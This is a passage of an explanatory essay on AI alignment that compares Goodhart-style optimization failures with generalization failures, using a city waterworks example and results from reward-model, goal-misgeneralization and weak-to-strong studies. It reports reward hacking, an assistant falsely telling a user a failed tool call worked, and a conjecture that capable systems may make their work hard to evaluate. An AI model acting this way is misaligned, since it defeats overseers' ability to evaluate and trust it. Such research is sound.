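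The opening part of *Value generalisation theory of change* goes further, arguing that most failures of alignment are failures of value generalization. It also holds that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems, at least not without generalization. This is hard to reconcile with a case like the faulty chlorine sensor, where the engineers' values are clear, the situation is routine, and they only need to be told that the sensor has drifted.

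Armstrong's standard of success may also be too low. Replying to a sceptical reader, he said that with a good theory one could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalizes human values at least as well as any human would. Meeting that standard would be a real achievement if people extend their values competently to unfamiliar situations, but if Dai is right that human answers there are close to random, an AI could match them and still be useless. Armstrong's method would also require a proper generalization to avoid known failures, such as Goodhart effects. This would rule out some bad generalizations without identifying a good one, just as infinitely many curves pass through the known factorials.

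## The view that the trouble is optimization against an imperfect measure

People who think optimization is the main danger can start from Dai's older picture of human judgement, in which people go wrong only in rare cases. Even rare errors cause trouble if something searches for the cases that produce them, so on this view it hardly matters how large the region of good judgement is. An engineer may overrate a proposal because she was tired, because a sensor had drifted, or because the treatment was new to her. A city that adopts the top-rated proposal will tend to pick overrated ones, whatever caused the error.

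Human approval, like a reward model, can be a faulty measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines Goodhart effects for goals and proxies in general, which includes human approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a mismatch between a reward model and its labels, and another between the labels and what people intend, as when labellers choose an option that only appears to be what they wanted.

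The view can also explain why people who judge ordinary drafts well might judge a trained system's output badly, since training has changed the sample they see. And it points to steps a developer can take, such as drawing fewer drafts or stopping training earlier.

### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the effect, which often occur together.

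Regressional Goodhart is purely statistical. The city picks the plan with the highest rating, and a very high rating usually reflects both quality and lucky error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose that at every dose the plant has used, more chlorine has meant fewer infections, so the engineers rate higher doses better. The top-rated plan might then use a dose far above any they have seen, where the by-products of chlorination do more harm than the extra disinfection prevents. In this example the engineers' rule was too simple, but the relationship itself can also change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit.

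Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Towns with safe water tend to get few complaints, so the engineers give plans some credit for a low complaint count. The correlation is real, but it exists because bad water causes complaints, so a plan that closes the complaints line lowers the count without changing the water.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A chemical supplier that knows the engineers trust tidy test reports could produce tidy reports for a mediocre product, and the city's selection process would then serve the supplier's goals. The other party could also be the policy. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture this variant, because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

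### What selection costs when errors are well behaved

The earlier calculation for the best-rated of a thousand plans was a regressional case. The score is $R = V + E$, where the true quality $V$ and the error $E$ follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, so $R$ has variance 2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58$. On average, half of that score, about 2.29, is quality.

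For other sizes of error, still with averages of zero, the rule that Gao and colleagues give for bell-curve errors is

$$\text{expected } V \text{ given } R \;=\; R \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the engineers' typical error doubles, the variance of $E$ becomes 4. The winning score among 1,000 drafts then rises to about 7.25, even though the winning draft's quality falls to about 1.45. The city is still better off with the engineers' choice than with a random draft, and choosing from more drafts would help further. Under regressional Goodhart, the winning score overstates quality, but selecting by score isn't harmful.

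*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes" and shrink each score by the known fraction. This corrects the city's expectations but doesn't change which draft it chooses, because the same draft still scores highest when every score shrinks by the same fraction.

### When the gain disappears

The reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a total of 4.58 is about 190 times as likely to come from a quality and an error of 2.29 each as from an average draft with an error of 4.58, because two moderate deviations together are much more likely than one huge one.

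Some quantities are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that their extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$. For a total score of 10, an average draft with an error of 10 is now roughly 17,000 times as likely as a draft with a quality of 5 and an error of 5. A very high score is then mostly evidence of a very large error.

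Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the drafts that qualify falls back to the average of all drafts as the required score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

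A cruder example shows the decline at realistic numbers of drafts. The bell curves stay the same, but one draft in 10,000 also contains a flaw that adds 20 points to its score without improving its quality.

| Drafts | Expected quality of the winner, bell-curve errors only | With the rare 20-point flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

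At 10,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and the city always chooses a flawed draft if there is one. Every flaw in this example is the same size, so with enough drafts the city would be choosing the best of many flawed ones, and quality would start rising again. If the errors had a heavy-tailed distribution instead, larger ones would keep turning up as the number of drafts grew.

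Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring about these two models, though one test was ambiguous. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, and the study measured reward-model scores, so it gives no evidence about the tail of human error.

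Light tails also guarantee little when error depends on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows the standard bell curve, and evaluators rate every plan perfectly except those within one point of average, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores come almost entirely from these middling plans when they receive large positive errors, so as the city selects harder, expected quality approaches a limit of 1. Independence between error and quality is an especially strong assumption for human evaluators. If Dai is right, their errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, which probably also differ in quality from familiar ones.

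### The curves of 2022

To compare ways of optimizing, researchers need a measure of how far training or selection has moved a policy. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model $\pi_0$ to the new policy $\pi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the new policy and the base model give each output the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the base model rarely produces. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

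For best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ drafts and keeps the one with the top score, the divergence has a simple formula. If no drafts tie, one that outscores a fraction $u$ of the base model's output is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to emerge from the selection as from the base model. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is zero for one draft, 1.4 nats for ten, 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand. Each extra nat takes nearly three times as many drafts.

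Gao and colleagues used this scale to measure how over-optimization develops. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models trained on its labels, and policies from the GPT-3 family then optimized against the proxies. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and $G$ for the gold model's score, measured from its starting level, the results fitted two curves:

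$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

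Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$ and held up better under optimization. More labels also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable systems are better at finding flaws in a measure, but models of that period may be a poor guide to current ones.

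People often cite these curves first as evidence for the view that optimization is the main problem. The curves show that optimizing a proxy can lower true quality. But the gold model supplies both the truth and the labels, so in the notation of the waterworks table, $V - H$ is zero by construction and the whole gap is in $H - R$. The experiments measured how a reward model fails under optimization. Gao and colleagues name the missing human part as the main limitation of their work.

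### Newer results

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow an economic model of employment contracts in which workers neglect the tasks their employer can't measure. In their version, an AI divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. Evaluators score only some of these qualities, and the AI's effort depends partly on the scores and partly on what the designer wants. They prove that the unscored qualities then tend to get less effort than they would in the ideal division.

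Suppose, for instance, that the city cares equally about low water cost and about safety in ten years, but can score only cost. Let the value of each equal the square root of the share of effort devoted to it, and let the score and the city's real objective influence the AI equally. The ideal split is half and half, but the AI devotes 80% of its effort to cost and 20% to long-term safety, so the total value falls from 1.41 to 1.34.

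That loss is relative to the ideal, which is a demanding comparison. If the same training also doubled the useful effort the AI could spend, the total would be 1.90, above the 1.41 from a perfect division of the original effort. So the theorem doesn't show that optimization makes things worse than no optimization. The emphasis on *finite* evaluation also seems slightly misplaced, because the harm comes from wrong or missing weights. Wang and Huang count one overall score as a single dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator behind it, but an overall score that gave every quality its proper weight would cause no distortion.

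Wang and Huang's argument about tools is more worrying. An AI with ten tools can use each of them well or badly, and if every pair of tools interacts, there are also 45 combinations to get right, which makes 55 things to check. With a hundred tools there are 5,050. Evaluators who can check five things per tool would cover 91% of what needs checking with ten tools, but only 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang also conjecture, while acknowledging that they haven't proved it, that capable systems will, even without trying to, produce work too complex to evaluate well, and that beyond some level of capability they will start putting effort into making it so.

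In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

As far as the data show, the model hadn't become much worse at law. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. Responses had grown until they filled the 256-token limit, and since the answer was supposed to come last, there was usually no room for it. The model got 65.7% right on the roughly 35 questions it did answer, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 questions are too few to conclude much.

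Even the "true" reward was an imperfect measure here. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the results work out to about 0.10 before training and 0.03 after. A developer who monitored only this number would have seen almost no change while the model stopped answering questions.

The run clearly shows that a policy will learn to do whatever earns reward, even with a small KL penalty. It is weak evidence about human approval, because the proxy was a hand-made formula that gave no reward for being right, and competent lawyers reading the responses would presumably have noticed the missing answers. The correlation between proxy and true reward also hovered around zero during training, so it isn't clear that there was a good relationship to collapse.

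### How a Goodhart effect can also be a distribution shift

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurred as optimization moved the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data. They suspected that ordinary noise wasn't the cause, because under the bell-curve assumptions of regressional Goodhart, quality would keep rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the models they tested, and likewise thought the best explanation was some dependence between error and quality.

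Extremal Goodhart is a distribution shift that selection causes. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and Manheim and Garrabrant compare a form of extremal Goodhart to what statisticians call out-of-sample prediction. The result is model distribution shift when a reward model extrapolates badly, and human-side shift when an engineer does.

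Suppose that engineers rate familiar plans correctly on average but overrate unfamiliar ones by 4 points. If 1% of a model's plans are unfamiliar before training, the average overrating is 0.04 points, which nobody would notice. If training against the ratings raises that share to 50%, the average rises to 2 points. This increase is a Goodhart effect. The 4-point error existed before training, and it is human-side shift if the familiar and unfamiliar plans are equally difficult and the engineers lack no information. Someone who blames optimization for the failure and someone who blames unfamiliarity can therefore both be right. The first would try to reduce the share of unfamiliar plans, while the second would try to reduce the engineers' error on them.

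Published terminology doesn't always separate these problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization pushing a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, which is both distribution shift and a Goodhart effect. It also lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" for reward hacking, although a policy can misgeneralize even when its reward was correct throughout.

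The same overlap explains why a reward model can do well in tests and still produce a bad policy. Test error is an average over a set of drafts. Regret, the value lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one available, depends on the drafts the policy produces. The 20-point flaw in one draft out of 10,000 adds only 0.002 points to the average error, and a test on 1,000 random drafts has a 90% chance of missing it. But a policy trained hard enough could produce the flaw every time. Gao and colleagues give a more ordinary mechanism, in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model would have low error on that data but learn to score longer answers higher at any length.

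Average error is still of some use to a developer. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal test error would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak evidence for it. The hypothesis may hold for the broad, gradual errors of similar models, but developers can't rely on it for rare, large errors.

### Limiting the pressure

During training, the usual penalty for drifting from the base model lowers the score $R$ by $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from that model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the curves). The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the base model's probability for each output by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, likewise interprets RLHF as an exponential tilting of the original distribution that can amplify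 a misspecified reward.

With the two bell curves, this tilting raises expected quality and expected error by exactly $1/\beta$ each, at a divergence of $1/\beta^2$. A stronger penalty shrinks both increases equally, so half of the apparent improvement is error at any penalty strength.

A strict penalty can do more against rare, large errors, such as the one-in-10,000 flaw described above. At a divergence of about 0.6 nats, a policy can include that flaw in one output out of ten, which adds 2 points to the average score. Using the same divergence to produce generally higher-scoring drafts would add only about 1.5 points, half of them real, so exploiting the flaw raises the score more. At 0.04 nats, exploiting the flaw raises the score less than producing higher-scoring drafts does, because the policy can include the flaw in only about one output in a hundred.

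With heavy tails, no limit on divergence is strict enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very rarely producing extremely overrated outputs. If the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, a policy that scores above a thousand 1% of the time raises its average by about 15 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. They add that training won't necessarily find such policies.

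Early stopping means ending training before true quality starts to fall. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They could locate the peak because they had a gold model, but a city has only its engineers to judge quality. If the engineers are making the mistake, their approval keeps rising after quality begins to fall, so they never get the signal to stop.

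Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, which reduces the errors peculiar to each. If half of the error variance comes from the raters and half from quirks of the individual reward model, averaging ten models raises the real share of the winning score from 50% to about 65%. An unlimited number would raise it only to 67%, because they all learned from the same ratings.

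A conservative reward goes further and lowers the scores of outputs whose scores are uncertain. This is the "just use Bayes" correction with a different fraction for each draft, so it can change the choice. A chlorine plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. A microbial film with a score of 4 and an error variance of 4 has an expected quality of 0.8, so the city should choose chlorine. This remedy comes closest of those here to dealing with human-side shift, but somebody has to know that the film's error variance is 4. If the estimate comes from disagreement among reward models, the models will agree on a mistake that all the engineers made, and the score will look certain.

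Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but this is a drawback when extreme outcomes really occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would disregard huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the training into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, where $\beta$ is the coefficient from their curves. The gain comes from bringing the reward model back into its range, and the regressional part does not change. Fresh ratings bring the reward model closer to the evaluators' judgments, which helps only to the extent that the evaluators judge the new drafts correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared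 blind spots.

### A single draft

All these remedies either reduce selection for a high score or bring that score closer to human judgement. A single draft from an untrained model involves no selection to reduce. The divergence formula gives zero for $n = 1$, and the expected error of a single draft in the bell-curve model is also zero.

That second zero is an assumption about the evaluators. If the engineers read one randomly drawn proposal for a microbial film and overrate it by five points, optimization didn't cause the error, so a theory of optimization can't explain why they overrate films but not chlorine plants.

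A defender can answer that deployed systems hardly ever produce unselected drafts. Training against approval has already shaped the policy, so even a single draft is in a sense selected. That is fair for deployed systems, and it means that experiments in which trained models mislead people can't separate the two explanations by themselves. But selection can only favour errors that evaluators are already disposed to make.

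Optimizing against an imperfect measure can also be harmless in exactly the case that worries Dai. If the engineers overrate every microbial film by the same five points, they still rank the films correctly. Choosing the highest-rated of a thousand then gives the city the best one, but building any of them is a mistake.

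## The view that the trouble is how models generalize

If the engineers overrate every microbial film by five points, the developer could have them rate only chlorine plants, which they judge well, and the reward model could apply their standards to everything else. An advanced system could then raise any number of questions outside its evaluators' range without anyone having to judge them. If a bad film still gets a high score, the decisive mistake is in how the reward model generalized from good ratings.

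This would be hard for a model that knew only the ratings, but pretrained models know much more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that, intuitively, a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to draw out what the model already knows. By the same reasoning, a model that represents what cold does to a microbial film may need to learn only that the engineers want the water to stay safe, and it might learn that from ratings of chlorine plants alone.

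The plan can fail if the reward model misjudges outputs unlike those it was trained on, as the river-trained model did with arsenic. It can also fail if the policy learns the wrong goal, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

The coin-collecting agent from the start of this reference comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). In 2022 they presented the work as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The agent played CoinRun, a game that automatically generates new levels with enemies and obstacles to dodge. It received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently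 to the end.

This reward involved no human judgement and was correct in every level. Anyone watching the agent run past the coin would have seen the mistake at once. CoinRun is therefore clean evidence that good evaluation during training isn't enough, but it has no bearing on whether people judge unfamiliar things well.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must track the reward during training but diverge from it later. Almost any real task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which pattern the learning algorithm favours. They expect it to favour proxies that are simpler than the real goal or are satisfied more often. In one of their mazes, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When they reversed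 the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were useless.

In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice was wrong only relative to what the designers intended.

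More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that replicated the result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information also generalized to the right goal. These fixes are easy if the designers know which feature to vary. Adding new cases to training is harder when people judge those cases badly, because somebody has to supply the right answers.

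With language models it is harder to tell a wrong aim from inability. Langosco and colleagues point out that this is difficult for supervised learning in general, where a model only learns to reproduce labels. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in a monitor, a model that reads another model's conversations and flags unsafe ones. In the monitor's training data, every call to an outside tool succeeds and is labeled "safe". When a call later fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked, the monitor treats the conversation as safe. The successful call corresponds to the end of the level, since it always came with the right answer in training. A monitor doesn't pursue a goal, so this isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, but the mistake has the same origin.

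### Reward models that learn something else

Developers can't directly check whether a reward model is right about things that nobody can measure. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed testing it on comparable shifts from one subject to another where the answers are known. In each of the 69 shifts they built, a reward model learns from one set of instructions and then picks the better of two responses to instructions from another.

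Many of the results looked excellent. After learning to judge answers to Python problems, LLaMA-30B, an open model of that year, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Clymer and colleagues divide this accuracy by that of a model tuned on the target subject, to account for the best a model could do, and call the ratio elicitation. Here it was 87%, which implies that a model tuned on history would have scored about 97%.

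They also built tests of what the reward models had learned. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the reply that broke the instruction. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and they shared common human misconceptions.

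Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned features that went with instruction-following in the training data, such as sounding like a helpful person on the internet, rather than learning to evaluate instruction-following itself. One piece of evidence is that, across the tests, LLaMA-30B agreed with the correct answer only 66% of the time, but agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that always picks whichever response the base model predicts better.

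A reward model can therefore generalize between very different subjects without having learned the intended standard, because it can rely on anything that accompanies good answers in both. Larger models generalized better between very different subjects but, on average, did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong standard. The best of seven tuning methods still performed close to or worse than random on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts. These models are old and covered only a narrow range of sizes, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The test design is still sound, and developers could repeat it on newer models.

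Clymer and colleagues add that average accuracy isn't enough if a policy will be trained against the reward model, which is the extremal Goodhart problem again.

### When continued training repairs the damage

None of this would matter much in the setting Paul Christiano describes in his 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

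If the waterworks meets these conditions, the city can try the river-trained reward model at a few groundwater plants. Some proposals will be bad, but the engineers will see the arsenic figures when they rate them, and can retrain the model on the new ratings. The same process also corrects a policy that has learned to reduce chlorine for its own sake, because the engineers will rate its actions very low as soon as they stop making sense. The process doesn't require anyone to foresee groundwater or a cholera outbreak.

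Christiano makes the argument more precise by comparing the AI with an aligned one over $T$ decisions. Begin with an imagined history in which the aligned model makes every decision. Replace its first decision with the real AI's, then its second, and continue to the end. The total loss is the sum of the losses from these single replacements, each measured as if the aligned model would make all later decisions. Training on a perfect objective works to reduce exactly these losses. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the AI can learn from an earlier one. The goal is then to keep

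$$\text{total loss} \;\le\; C\,\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

for some constant $C$. If $C$, $\rho$ and $k$ are all 1, a hundred decisions may cost up to 10 in total, or 0.1 each. Ten thousand decisions may cost up to 100 in total, but only 0.01 each. Early mistakes matter less and less as the system keeps learning, unless a single decision is ruinous ($\rho$ is huge) or retraining is very slow ($k$ is).

The bound is proven only for convex loss functions, roughly those with a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex. Christiano still thought it reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks, and said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

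The argument doesn't cover irreversible decisions. Christiano divided alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and a policy that misgeneralizes once at a critical moment falls under the second.

### What fresh labels carry with them

The repair depends on a perfect objective, and the engineers' ratings are imperfect. Suppose retraining makes the reward model's score, $R$, exactly match the engineers' rating, $H$. As before, $V$ is a proposal's true quality.

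| Proposal | $V$ | $H$ | $R$ before new ratings | $R$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater plant with arsenic | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Microbial film, which the old reward model also overrates | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Microbial film, which the old reward model scores nearly correctly | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

New ratings fully correct the groundwater mistake but not the film error in the second row. Retraining can remove $H - R$, the model's error in predicting people, but not $V - H$. The low-stakes setting is therefore useful for isolating human-side shift, because retraining corrects model shift there and any error that persists came from the ratings. Some of that error may not be human-side shift, since an undetected faulty sensor would produce the same numbers as the second row.

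In the last row, the new ratings do harm. The reward model had extended the engineers' standards from chlorine plants to films better than the engineers could, and retraining taught it their mistake. New labels on unfamiliar questions are worth collecting only when people judge those questions better than the model does by extrapolating from familiar ones. A developer who can't find out $V$ doesn't know which row applies. Their choice will then depend on whether they distrust how models generalize, which favours labelling everything, or how people judge unfamiliar questions, which favours leaving the films unlabelled.

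People can learn from their mistakes too. When the film fails in its second winter, the engineers will find out and rate the next one lower. But this takes two years, and a city that approves one film a month will have approved two dozen by then. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that people get no feedback on for years. He also thought a low-stakes world could still be very risky if people can't understand what the AI is doing, because things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". One reader who later reviewed the post said existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem, which may be fair for work people can check but doesn't follow for the films.

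Christiano was reluctant to assume that a model with a good objective will generalize correctly. He thought generalization from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't was a core issue, inseparable from finding a good objective.

### Learning from easy cases

Researchers have tested that step by training models on easy problems with reliable answers and then giving them hard ones. In the GENIES experiments, LLaMA-30B learned to judge easy Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles, and then scored 75% on much harder ones. Some later studies found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data.

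*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Its results may differ from those of earlier work partly because it defined "easy" differently. Earlier work measured difficulty using people, language models or both, while the 2025 study used only models. For supervision, the relevant distinction is between what people can and can't judge, and model-based measures of difficulty may not match it.

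An unfamiliar problem is also different from a harder version of a familiar one. A microbial film, for example, is a different kind of system from a chlorine plant. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) directly compares how models handle added complexity and a change of representation. Qwen models trained on simpler instances of a task usually improved on more complex ones too, such as five-step plans after training on three-step plans. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, training barely helped and sometimes hurt. These results concern what models can do rather than which standard they apply, but they suggest that success on harder versions of a familiar problem is poor evidence about how a model will handle a new kind of problem.

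### Learning from weak supervisors

The other approach accepts flawed labels on hard questions and hopes that the model will generalize correctly despite the flaws. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested it in 2023 using small models in place of human labelers. They trained a small "weak" model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger "strong" model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels to estimate how well it could do.

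They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) have kept:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. If it reaches 70% by learning from the weak supervisor's labels, it has closed 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. At 62%, the PGR is 0.1. At 58%, it is −0.1, because the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

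The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller, and almost nothing when it was tiny. On the reward-modelling task, which used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10%. This task is the closest to the waterworks, and Burns and colleagues inferred from the result that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

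The researchers improved results on the language tasks by adding a simple training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term didn't help everywhere, and on reward modelling they remained far from recovering the full gap.

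A student trained to copy its teacher can surpass it only if the real task is easier to learn than the teacher's peculiar errors, and if training ends before the student learns those errors too. With unlimited data and training, the student should copy the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and have a PGR of zero. When the gap in size between student and teacher was large, accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell within a single pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long.

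### Whether weak models err as people do

What a student learns therefore depends largely on whether the supervisor's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose evaluators mislabel 30% of proposals. If the mistakes are random, the majority label among a hundred similar proposals will be right more than 99.99% of the time, and a student can learn the correct rule. If the 30% consists of all the microbial films, a thousand more films won't help, because they will be mislabeled too. The student would have to contradict those labels and use what it learned elsewhere to judge films correctly. Human-side shift is likely to produce shared, systematic errors like these.

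Burns and colleagues raised the objection themselves. Small models may make different mistakes from people judging superhuman work. A future model will probably also represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's. Theorists call the extreme case a human simulator, a model that reports what its evaluators would say rather than what is true. The experiments may also have been too easy, because the strong models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work. Clymer and colleagues also concede that a model could pass their tests by imitating human judgement.

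Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers also tried artificial supervisors with different kinds of error. The students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, but the confidence term could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. These results are encouraging, but the confidence term strengthens the student's existing predictions, right or wrong. If the student's most prominent concept is "what an agreeable person would write", as the GENIES results suggest it sometimes was, more confidence could entrench it.

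The 2023 design also differs from the situation Dai worries about in a more basic way. The weak supervisors did their tasks badly, but the examples they labelled came from the same tasks they had trained on. To imitate human-side shift, a supervisor would have to learn in one setting and give labels in another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests this with image classifiers, training a strong model on labels that a weak model gave to images unlike the weak model's training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model ended up worse than the weak one. Corrupted photographs are very different from water treatment, and a classifier can't reason about why an image looks strange. But this is the closest of these experiments to the situation Dai describes, and its results are much less reassuring than those of 2023.

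### A PGR of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

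The test set included data from different sources than the training set, so the result isn't limited to familiar examples. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly rather than reached a fundamental limit.

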